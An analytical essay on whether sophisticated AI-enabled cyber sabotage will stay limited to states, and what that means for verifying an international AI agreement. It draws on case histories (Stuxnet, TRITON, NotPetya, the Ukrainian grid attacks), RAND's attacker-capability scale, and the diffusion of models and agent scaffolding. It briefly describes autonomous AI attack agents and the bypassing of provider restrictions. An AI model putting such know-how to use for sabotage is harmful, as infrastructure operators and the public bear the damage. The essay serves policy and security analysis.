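# Would sophisticated AI-enabled sabotage stay limited to states, and what does the answer mean for verification?

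## What counts as sophisticated sabotage, and what verification does

AI-enabled sabotage is the covert use of AI systems to disrupt, degrade or destroy someone else's systems, infrastructure or projects. The target might be an electricity company, a bank's records, or a rival country's attempt to train a powerful AI model. Analysts disagree about who will be able to carry out serious attacks. Some think these will still require a state's money, staff, intelligence and patience, while others expect criminal groups, terrorists and individuals to manage them too as models and tools spread.

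Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI has to decide whom inspectors should monitor, which depends on who could use AI for sophisticated sabotage. If only states can do serious damage, inspectors can concentrate on a few governments and on the large data centres where companies train and run the strongest models. If small groups can do it too, inspectors also have to consider many people who own no data centre and whom no treaty binds directly.

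The matter has some diplomatic urgency because the two governments will begin talks on advanced AI by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the government whose company lost control of a system can use the channel to tell the other. A deliberate attack is more awkward. Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospitals in several Chinese cities. If only a state could have built the agent, Washington is one of a few suspects, but if a criminal gang could also have built it, Beijing has to weigh an American denial that might well be true.

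### Three readings of "limited to states"

The claim that sabotage will stay limited to states can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest reading is that states will be first. This is easy to believe, because the United States and China host the leading AI companies and have experienced hacking agencies. It is also a weak claim, since someone can accept it and still expect criminals to catch up within a couple of years.

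A much stronger reading is that only states will be able to carry out such sabotage, at least for as long as the agreement lasts. Defending this claim requires a reason to think that diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to actors with less money and skill, will stall before it reaches private groups. Diffusion might stall if the capability stays expensive, or if using it depends on something that money doesn't easily buy, such as a government's protection from arrest.

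Another argument is that only states will want to carry out sophisticated sabotage. On this view, capable private groups may well exist, but they have better things to do. Criminals, for example, need victims who can pay, and a victim whose business has collapsed can't. That is a sensible generalisation about criminals, but the argument has to hold for every capable group, including terrorist organisations and employees with a grudge. Some private groups may even be more willing than states to commit sabotage. A state able to wreck a rival's power grid may hold back because the rival could retaliate, while a group with no territory has less to fear from retaliation.

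How long an agreement's rules for governments would work depends on which of these readings is right. If states are merely the first to carry out such sabotage, the rules work for a while, and the agreement's designers need to know how long. If only states are able to do it, the rules keep working. If only states are willing to do it, the rules work until some capable group changes its mind, and inspecting data centres would not reveal that change.

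The word "state" is also imprecise. Governments hire contractors and tolerate proxies, which are groups that act for a state or with its support while appearing separate from it. Some of the hackers in APT41, a contractor group with ties to the Chinese state, have also attacked video game companies for their own profit. Such hackers could build a tool for a government and then use it for private gain, without anyone outside the group acquiring it.

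### Sabotage, espionage and extortion

The goal of sabotage is to cause the victim a loss, but most hostile activity on computer networks has other goals. Spies copy information and usually leave the victim's systems running, because the value of the operation depends on nobody noticing. Extortionists interrupt the victim's work, or threaten to, in order to get paid, so they have to announce the attack and offer the victim a way to recover.

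Attacks with different aims can have similar effects. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, in 2021 wanted a ransom, but the company still stopped pumping fuel. Spies, extortionists and saboteurs also all have to get into a network and stay there, so a foothold that an intelligence service gained for spying can later be used for sabotage. In version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers publicly attributed state operations, espionage accounts for about 60 per cent of incidents, disruption for 28 per cent and more serious degradation for 11 per cent. The true share of espionage is probably higher, because the dataset includes only operations that were discovered and blamed on a government, and a copied file is easier to overlook than a wiped network.

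"Sophisticated" also needs a definition, because almost anyone can commit sabotage by knocking a website offline for an afternoon. The dispute is about multi-stage campaigns against well-defended targets, the kind that take skilled people months to carry out. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent is an AI system that could run such a campaign for weeks or months without continuous human direction. Whether one is built, and who gets it, matters a great deal to both sides.

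### Four kinds of damage

The knowledge and resources an attacker needs depend on what they want to break. The four kinds of damage below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to cause.

The first type is mass data destruction, in which an attacker releases software that erases data beyond recovery on as many machines as it reaches. Russia's NotPetya did this on a large scale in 2017. It also spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Destroying data on many machines proved easier than controlling which machines were hit. That lack of control is a serious drawback for a government, but perhaps not for a group that doesn't care whom it hurts.

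Dismantling an economic sector takes much more planning. The attackers have to learn which firms and services the rest depend on, quietly gain access to many of them, and then erase some data and falsify other data, so that a bank, for example, can't tell which of its balances are correct. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a major attack on a payments system and estimated that it would cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years.

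Temporary physical disruption means stopping a power station, a railway or a chemical plant by interfering with its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration. The machinery survives, but recovery can take weeks because engineers often have to reprogram industrial controllers one at a time, whereas IT staff can restore many office computers at once from backups.

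Permanent physical destruction is the hardest kind of sabotage. The standard example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. To defeat the safeguards that software controls, an attacker needs people who understand the process and quite possibly real equipment to practise on. Ships and aircraft have less of this protection, because a moving vehicle can't always fail safely. In 2024, a cargo ship accidentally lost power and brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge, and estimates for a new bridge run to about $5 billion.

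The difficulty of an attack is only loosely related to the harm it does. On those figures, losses from the payments attack would be about two hundred times the cost of the bridge. The comparison is crude, since one number comes from a model and the other from construction estimates for a single structure. But an agreement that prevented only the hardest attacks could still fail to prevent the most damaging ones.

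Who could carry out sabotage may well depend on the kind, because each kind requires a different scarce resource. For mass data destruction, that resource is largely skilled labour, and skilled digital labour is what AI agents supply most directly. For destroying a turbine, it may be a test rig and someone who has spent a career on turbines. Criminals might therefore manage mass data destruction while only states can destroy turbines. An attack on a rival's AI training run doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. If it subtly corrupted the data, the victim would lose months of work without anything visibly breaking.

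### How much an attacker has to spend

Saying that an attack needs "a state" is a claim about resources, so a scale for measuring them is useful. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, built one for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their models' trained parameters from theft. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the full definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and the table condenses them.

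| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
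| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
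| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The OC levels mark thresholds on a continuum, and each includes everything below it. They grade operations rather than actors, so a first-rate criminal group that launches a careless, indiscriminate attack is working at OC2, and an intelligence agency can also run a cheap operation. OC5 operations are rare even for the strongest states, while the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC3 covers very different kinds of operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that insiders and outside gangs share the level because robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures differ.

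The line between private groups and states falls between OC3 and OC4. The budget grows only tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, which a successful criminal group could perhaps find. The differences in kind are OC4's legal cover, its power to intercept communications, and its staff who can recruit human sources or enter buildings. AI agents might replace a good part of OC4's hundred people, but it is much less clear how they would replace a government that declines to prosecute. Anyone who argues that small groups will catch up therefore has to show either that AI makes up for these state advantages or that a given kind of sabotage never needed them.

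RAND also rated how feasible 38 methods of attack would be at each level. Eight looked infeasible up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5, which suggests that a limited set of methods is available only to states. The ratings deserve some caution because the experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom three, and many of those with national security backgrounds said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The budgets are also a little misleading, since a state that has already paid for its tools and access can run another operation cheaply. Finally, RAND built the scale around theft, and stealing a file takes different skills from destroying a turbine, so a level that suffices for one may not suffice for the other.

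### A rule, a prover, a verifier and something to observe

Verification means finding out whether someone is following a rule. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, starts with parents checking whether their child has brushed. They need no special equipment because the evidence is usually plain. Checking a nuclear-armed state is harder because information about it may be incomplete, secret and deliberately misleading. Harack argues that verifying AI looks more like arms control.

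Verification has the same parts in either case: a rule, a prover whose compliance is in question, a verifier that checks it, and something observable that differs depending on whether the prover complies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is strict about the last requirement. A promise about the location of certain physical objects is verifiable in principle, but a promise about what a government intends is not, though it may be useful as a statement of norms. That is awkward for the claim that only states will want to commit sabotage, because it makes the agreement's safety depend on intentions, which a verifier can't observe.

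A verifier can gather some of the evidence alone, through satellites or spies. The rest needs the prover's help, and here the two sides' interests conflict, because evidence that a facility is harmless may also show a rival how to attack it. Harack and colleagues design for a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it. Verification catches such a party's violations, and the prospect of getting caught deters it from cheating. It also lets an honest party prove its honesty, which may be worth as much in a tense relationship. Punishing a cheat is a separate task, though a verifier's findings are of little use if nobody will act on them.

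How good verification must be depends on what a violator could gain. States held off from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had worked out how to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Verification has never had to be perfect. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, made this point in 1988 about the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and defended its layers of procedures as good enough.

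### Checking how AI is made and checking how it is used

A rule about AI can govern either development or use. Rules on development cover which models a company may train, on how many chips, and in which data centres. They often apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation or size of chip cluster. Rules on use cover what people do with a model once it exists. Harack and colleagues treat the two separately and emphasise development. They compare governing development to controlling coal and steel rather than tanks, because states find it easier to reach stable agreements about the sources of power than about power itself.

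A rule against sabotage restricts a use of AI. It has the usual parts, but the observable part is weak, because people can see that a power station has stopped without being able to tell who broke the rule. The verifier has to rely on attribution, which means establishing with stated confidence who carried out an attack and who directed it. Harack and colleagues point out that states can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, and that a state under attack often can't discover who is attacking. They think this is one reason cyberattacks are widespread while wars between states are rare, since an invader can expect its victim to know whom to retaliate against.

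Checking AI development can control sabotage indirectly, to the extent that nobody can commit the sabotage without first doing something large and visible. Training a leading model is large and visible. When Harack and colleagues wrote, it took tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But they note that once a developer has published a large model, others can modify it and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Such a model is called open-weight because its trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it without the developer seeing. Modifying one to make it better at hacking is also development, strictly speaking, but an inspector looking for giant data centres would miss it.

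Use can sometimes be detected, however. A customer who reaches a model through a company's service leaves records with that company, and the company can check who the customer is before selling anything sensitive. One copy of a model on a desktop computer draws no attention, but running thousands of copies in parallel for months takes a great deal of hardware, which somebody has to own, power and pay for. How much computing a sabotage campaign takes, and how quickly that amount falls, therefore affects both who can afford the attack and whether a verifier could notice the machines behind it.

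## The case that only states could do it

People who expect sophisticated sabotage to stay limited to states argue mainly from history. Governments with large intelligence services have been trying to break machinery through computer networks for about two decades, and they have seldom succeeded. A criminal gang with a good AI model should struggle too, unless the model supplies what those governments found scarce.

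On this view, an attacker needs detailed intelligence about the target, engineers who understand it, equipment to test on, and access that lasts for months or years. It also needs an organisation that can bring these together and survive several failures. AI could supply some of these requirements much more easily than others.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the model case because it used software to destroy machinery, which most attempts have failed to do. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has officially confirmed it. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zürich, explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that the attackers could wreck the centrifuges by closing valves or by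 changing the rotation speed. The breakages came at seemingly random times, so the Iranians took them for ordinary faults and even dismissed some of their own scientists as incompetent.

The attack took extensive preparation. The attackers mapped the plant and built a replica of part of it, using centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, to test their code repeatedly on real machines. They needed nuclear scientists to make the replica accurate. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, reports that a Dutch mole posed as a mechanic at the site and collected intelligence for updating and installing the worm. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, puts the development time at five years.

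Nobody has published an official budget for Stuxnet. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2024 that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had put the cost at one to two billion dollars. That would reach or exceed the ceiling of OC5, the top level of RAND's scale, though the figure may well cover more than the worm itself. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of security and technology, concluded in a 2017 article that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also judged that both sides valued the stakes at roughly a hundred times what they spent. Few private groups have both a goal they value that highly and the money to pursue it this way.

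All this effort destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges out of several thousand, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't halt it. The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. After that, the Iranians knew to suspect sabotage whenever centrifuges failed, so the deception would be much harder to repeat.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet contradicts three beliefs many analysts then held: that hacking would help weak countries against strong ones, make attack easier than defence, and undermine deterrence by hiding the attacker. In his view, turning a software flaw into a working weapon is complex enough to slightly favour strong countries and to give defenders a better chance than people had assumed. He also thought that covert attacks appeal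 most when deterrence is working, because open force is then too dangerous. This fits Smeets's account of the White House, in which President Obama worried about the operation's legality but saw it as a third option between more diplomacy and a bombing raid.

Stuxnet may have been part of a larger effort. Chris Morton's history of the operation connects it to Duqu and Flame, two related pieces of malware, and to an American campaign code-named Olympic Games. Lindsay now treats it as part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to an event notice from the Hertie School. If so, a newcomer trying to match Stuxnet would also have to match some of that accumulated work. But Stuxnet's attackers wanted to break particular machines in a guarded plant, and to keep doing so without the owner noticing. An attacker with a less demanding goal would need less preparation.

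### Knowing the target

Rob Joyce, who led the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency (NSA), has said that success depends above all on knowing a network better than its owner does. States gather this knowledge long before they need it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, keeps a database of computers that belong to the engineers and administrators who run other people's networks. It broke into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company, and worked inwards in stages during 2010 and 2011 until it reached the core systems.

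AI could supply a good part of this. Much intelligence work is reading manuals, network diagrams and stolen emails, often in a foreign language, and AI agents can do that quickly and in bulk. An agent already inside a network could also sort the documents there and send out only the useful ones, which is less conspicuous than copying everything.

AI can't pose as a mechanic, however. When operators isolate sensitive equipment from every outside network, an attacker needs a person to carry something in. Isolation protects a facility like Natanz, but few ordinary businesses use it. In a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 16 per cent of organisations had isolated their operational technology or safety systems in this way. Private attackers can also get intelligence for almost nothing from an employee with a grudge, who already knows where everything is.

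### Engineers and test equipment

An attacker who breaks into a power company's computers still has to learn how to operate its equipment. Sandworm, a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, spent about five months getting from the office networks of Ukrainian power companies to the systems that control physical equipment. According to Maschmeyer, it then needed another fourteen months to learn how to operate those systems. AI could probably shorten those fourteen months, because textbooks and equipment manuals cover the general principles of running a substation. It would help less with undocumented practices at a particular plant, which a state can learn by hiring someone who used to work there.

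The TRITON attack is the best evidence that general knowledge isn't enough. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They were apparently preparing to cause physical destruction, but they accidentally triggered a shutdown, and then a second one, which led investigators to the malware.

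The American government blames Russia for TRITON, though some accounts attribute it to Iran. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, for building tools that made the attack possible. American prosecutors later charged one of its employees. The Russian attribution makes TRITON stronger evidence for the view that only states could do it, because it means even a government laboratory with specialist staff couldn't handle the controllers reliably.

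Attackers avoid such mistakes by practising, and good practice facilities are expensive. Many European militaries have cyber ranges, copies of real networks used for training and testing, that cost a few million each. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the US Army is spending about a billion dollars on its own, and he treats that sort of investment as one of the better signs of a serious force. AI is a weak substitute for these facilities. It can write a simulation of a plant, but the simulation will be wrong wherever the attacker's information is wrong, and the attacker may not find out until the real attack.

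Even a perfect copy of the control system wouldn't help an attacker defeat a mechanical safeguard such as a pressure relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel overcomes it, and then the valve opens and lets the contents escape. No computer is involved, so the relief valve will still open even if an attacker controls every computer on the site, closes the wrong valves and falsifies every reading. Engineers review the ways a process could fail and check that at least one safeguard against each catastrophe doesn't depend on software. Where they have done this properly, greater skill doesn't help an attacker, even a state.

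These safeguards prevent explosions, but a plant that has vented its contents or tripped its safety system has usually stopped working. The TRITON attackers failed because they wanted something worse than a shutdown. A group that only wanted to stop production would have considered both accidental shutdowns successes.

### Time inside the network

Once inside a network, an attacker has to stay unnoticed while it learns the system and waits for the right moment. This takes continuous skilled work, so even a large intelligence service can keep only a limited number of footholds, and a destructive attack usually exposes the one it uses. States therefore tend to save their access for spying.

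Maschmeyer turns this into a general theory. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in somebody else's system. An attacker wants speed (a short time between starting the operation and producing an effect), intensity (how badly each target suffers, combined with how many targets there are), and control over both the system and the consequences. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, improving one of these tends to worsen the other two, and that an attacker can maximise at most two. Hurrying leaves less time for reconnaissance, so mistakes become more likely. Reaching more computers gives more people a chance to notice the operation. Careful control takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets.

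He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports and interviews in Kyiv.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | Two to three months | Disrupted the commission's computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours | Employees switched to manual control |
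| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of the city for 75 minutes | The more destructive component failed, and staff switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Six months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | The malware spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | The attackers restricted its spread, and most victims were in Russia |

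The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut the country's daily energy consumption by about 0.015 per cent, and Ukrainian newspapers didn't put it on their front pages. The 2016 attack, which also cut power, could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but the hackers had missed a quirk in how the machinery read network addresses, so it received meaningless data. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the attackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up".

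Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced a similar result on a larger scale. David Cattler and Daniel Black wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that on the first day Russia used more destructive malware than the world's other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. Its most consequential cyber operation disabled satellite modems and disrupted Ukrainian military communications, but only until troops switched to other channels. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that missiles and other conventional attacks did several orders of magnitude more damage than cyberattacks. Cheap drones have also damaged Ukraine's electricity grid far more than hackers have.

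This is good evidence that sabotage by hacking is hard, but it is less clear that it will stay hard. Bateman attributes Russia's poor results partly to its lack of a large standing cyber force that could keep up the pace, and AI agents would relieve that shortage of skilled labour. They could maintain many footholds at once and adapt when a defender changes something. Maschmeyer's trade-offs would remain, but they hold only when other things are equal. An attacker with a thousand AI agents could do more reconnaissance in the same month, and so gain some control without losing speed. A second check might have caught the error in Kyiv. AI wouldn't remove the conflict between scale and secrecy, because every extra victim adds another chance of discovery.

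Discovery doesn't always stop an attack, either. All the power companies hit in 2015 had found the intruders months earlier and done nothing, so Maschmeyer credits luck more than stealth. He also measures success by whether an operation advanced Russia's political goals or shifted the balance of power. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) replied that operations become less effective as an actor's goals become more important and more urgent. Maschmeyer's standard for success is reasonable for a government trying to change a neighbour's foreign policy, but a group that only wants to cause losses can succeed without meeting it.

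### Organisation

*No Shortcuts* (Smeets, 2022) explains why governments struggle to build a hacking force. Smeets divides the requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and he thinks people matter most. A hacking force needs technical staff to find flaws, write and test code, and run the operation. It also needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, strategists, lawyers, and people to register accounts and buy equipment. Smeets plays down previously unknown software flaws, which get most of the attention, because known flaws are often enough. Suppliers take an average of 150 days to fix flaws in industrial control systems, and operators then take more time to install the fixes.

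More than 40 states had set up military cyber commands by 2022. Yet only a few countries, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively conduct operations, according to Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts*. The argument is that if most governments can't build a working force, private groups have little hope of doing so.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the obstacles apply only to governments. German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate to attack and can't operate in peacetime, so their staff get little practice and the best are hard to keep. Military routine also suits hackers poorly. A criminal group needs no parliamentary or legal approval, and its members practise every day. AI could fill many of the other posts on Smeets's list, including the linguists, the programmers and many of the analysts.

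The Belarusian Cyber Partisans show that a private group can organise itself for sabotage. The group, which opposes Alexander Lukashenko's government, attacked Belarus's railways after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and disrupted some Russian military supplies on their way there. Smeets wonders whether such a small group has kept up its momentum since then. Sustaining a campaign may be harder than starting one, and AI might help a group sustain it by doing the routine work.

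The best historical example for this view comes from outside computing. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, trained scientists and wealth that some estimates put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It wanted to kill on a vast scale and built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin, but the factory never reached its intended output. The cult's attempts at biological weapons apparently killed nobody. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but used a harmless strain found in animal vaccines. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a hastily made, impure batch of sarin. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far short of the scale the cult wanted.

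Aum had money and scientists but still couldn't turn them into a reliable weapon. Part of the problem was a lack of practical laboratory skill, which people acquire mostly by doing the work. Researchers have since run a trial to test how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Unlike a chemical, which has to be made afresh for each batch, a working program can be copied perfectly. Aum is therefore a better guide to sabotage that destroys machinery, where an attacker also needs hands-on experience, than to sabotage that destroys data.

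In 2000 Japanese police discovered that firms linked to the Aum cult had written software for government agencies and many companies, including a system that tracked police vehicles. Subcontracting had given Aum the kind of access that intelligence services work for years to get, but there is no public evidence that it used this access for sabotage. This supports the claim that capable groups often lack the will to attack, but it also suggests that a private group can get inside important systems without a state's help.

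### Room to fail

Operations often fail, as Smeets points out, and they can fail at any stage. An attacker may never get in, the defenders may notice early, or the final step may not work. States can absorb these failures. Sandworm's two attacks on the power grid achieved very little, and the unit went on to release NotPetya the year after the second. The United States later charged six GRU officers over these and other attacks, but it can't arrest them while they stay in Russia. A private group that fails may lose its savings, and its members may go to prison.

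AI can't protect anyone from arrest, but it can make each attempt cheaper and let a group try many targets without caring which attempt succeeds. Some gangs also live in countries that leave them alone as long as they attack foreigners, so they get some state protection without working for the state.

Governments are less tolerant of failure in another respect. Western militaries usually have to show in advance that an attack will produce a specific effect at a specific time without harming bystanders. After Stuxnet, the United States drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus to damage Iranian infrastructure widely if nuclear negotiations failed, but never carried it out. The small number of destructive attacks therefore reflects restraint as well as difficulty, and it is hard to tell from history how much each contributed. Attackers without that restraint may find sabotage easier than the record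 suggests.

### The sceptics of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that cyberattacks haven't historically done that much damage. NotPetya, possibly the costliest ever, caused about $10 billion in losses, and most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. He also thought that a serious attack on infrastructure requires too many different skills, applied independently in unfamiliar systems, and that an AI able to get into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

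Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said AI agents told to break into a network were doing poorly. He expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it for good. Software tools might one day remove most flaws before a product goes on sale.

Both men attached caveats. Schneier expected the attacking systems to improve and called the period before defenders catch up "kind of scary". He was noticeably more worried in an October 2025 essay with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, in which they argued that AI agents were getting better at every phase of an attack faster than most specialists had expected. Halstead's second argument is about timing. If AI acquires the skills he listed, the barrier falls for anyone who can use it, and states would keep their advantage only while such systems remained scarce or expensive.

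His argument from past damage is harder to dismiss, but it relies on attacks that people carried out with little help from AI. Most of those attackers wanted money or secrets and had no reason to cause as much damage as they could.

### When precision doesn't matter

Most of the barriers come from the need for precision, and many damaging attacks need very little. Smeets compares an untargeted attack to stealing a handbag from a parked car on a dark street, which anyone with a hammer can do. He thinks someone who has taken one hacking course could manage such an attack. A targeted attack is more like stealing the handbag at two in the afternoon from a moving car with a particular number plate, which requires planning, surveillance and probably a team.

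The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline disrupted its billing system and other office computers but never reached the equipment that moves the fuel. The company shut down the pipeline, partly because it couldn't charge customers and partly because it feared the malware would spread. The attackers stopped a major fuel supply without pipeline engineers, a test site or years of access.

NotPetya illustrates the same point on a larger scale, even though a state was behind it. It was the quickest of the Russian operations apart from the failed attack on the election, and it did by far the most damage, cutting Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5 per cent. One expert told Maschmeyer it was "technically simple". The attackers entered through a small Ukrainian software firm that hadn't updated its server since 2013, and hid the malware in a routine update to its accounting program.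 Maschmeyer considers the loss of control harmful to Russia, because sanctions and indictments followed, but these might worry a terrorist group much less.

Crude attacks also face a barrier. NotPetya spread so fast because it used tools that had leaked from American intelligence, and Smeets agrees that the damage would probably have been smaller without them. In a study of AI-enabled worms, Halstead and Luca Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for flaws of this quality, which work without the victim clicking on anything, give the attacker full privileges, and affect more than ten million systems. These flaws are becoming rarer as companies patch faster. AI agents might manage without one by breaking into many organisations separately, through lesser flaws, and destroying their data at the same moment. That would take far more work than releasing a worm, but it could all be done at a keyboard,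 without a centrifuge or a mole.

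## The case that smaller actors will be able to do it

People who expect smaller groups to carry out sophisticated sabotage mostly agree that states will do it first, but they argue that the skill will then spread the way software does, as AI systems take over the work of skilled hackers. An intelligence service can try to keep its experienced staff, but if a program does some of their work, anyone who gets the file can copy it for almost nothing.

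A small group could get such a system in several ways. It could train or run a model for less than the first developer paid, download an open-weight model, obtain a stolen one, or misuse one that a company sells as a service. It can then use existing software to turn any of these models into an agent.

### Cheaper models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how falling costs affect developers with different budgets. In the model, an investment buys a number of computing operations, and those operations produce a level of performance. Better hardware provides more operations per dollar and better algorithms produce more performance per operation, so the same money buys more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

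This improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Developers can also get more performance from a given budget, so those with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

Both effects can hold at once because they come from the same fall in costs. Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a fixed training budget, and a model gains some dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain threshold. As costs fall, the large company passes the threshold first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By then the large company's models are far past it. So states could keep their lead over private groups even as those groups acquire abilities that only states once had.

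Leading companies have also increased their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies publish less about their methods than they used to, which makes it harder for others to benefit from their discoveries. Both trends widen the performance gap between the leaders and everyone else, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance can still fall.

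The value of the lead depends on the target. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements made little practical difference. Hacking a neglected network probably has a similar ceiling. A much weaker attacker might have broken into the outdated server that let in NotPetya. But to attack a company that uses strong AI to find and fix its own flaws, an attacker needs a better model than the company has. States may therefore remain the only actors able to attack the best-guarded targets, while many other groups become able to attack the rest.

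Running a model costs money too, so even a group with a free one would have to pay for the computing or steal it.

### Getting a model without training it

Few small groups would train a leading model themselves, but they can download an open-weight one without that expense, and the developer can't take it back. They still need hardware and someone who can adapt the model to the task, and open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones.

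Theft would give a group a leading model immediately. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, and states are probably the most likely to succeed. A stolen model is also more useful to a thief with the specialists to adapt and run it. China has them, whereas Russia has lost many of its technical workers since invading Ukraine. Theft may therefore spread capabilities mainly among states at first, and criminals may get them only if a thief or an employee leaks or sells the model.

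Buying access to a commercial model is the cheapest route. Kyle Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and program better than almost any human. But the provider can refuse requests and close accounts. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the technical basis for civilians to run autonomous attacks already exists, though developers deliberately restrict it, and that access will probably widen. An attacker needs only one provider that offers a capable model with weak restrictions, or a reliable way to bypass stronger ones.

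### The software around the model

To work as an agent, a model needs additional software, which developers call scaffolding. It lets the model use tools, keep notes and divide a job among several copies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists several frameworks for building agents, including LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, as well as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Moltbook, a social platform for agents, registered more than 770,000 of them within weeks of its launch. Many civilians can already set up an agent and leave it to work, but this is little evidence that their agents could break into a defended network.

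Shared software matters because experts have to build it only once. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe an attacking system made of specialised modules, one of which plans the operation and directs the others. They found that AI tools could already perform, with little or no help, every stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker carries out its mission inside the target. They thought the remaining work was mostly integration.

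That may be too optimistic about the last stage, which is where the Kyiv substation attack of 2016 and TRITON went wrong. That stage is probably a smaller obstacle for an attacker who only wants to delete files.

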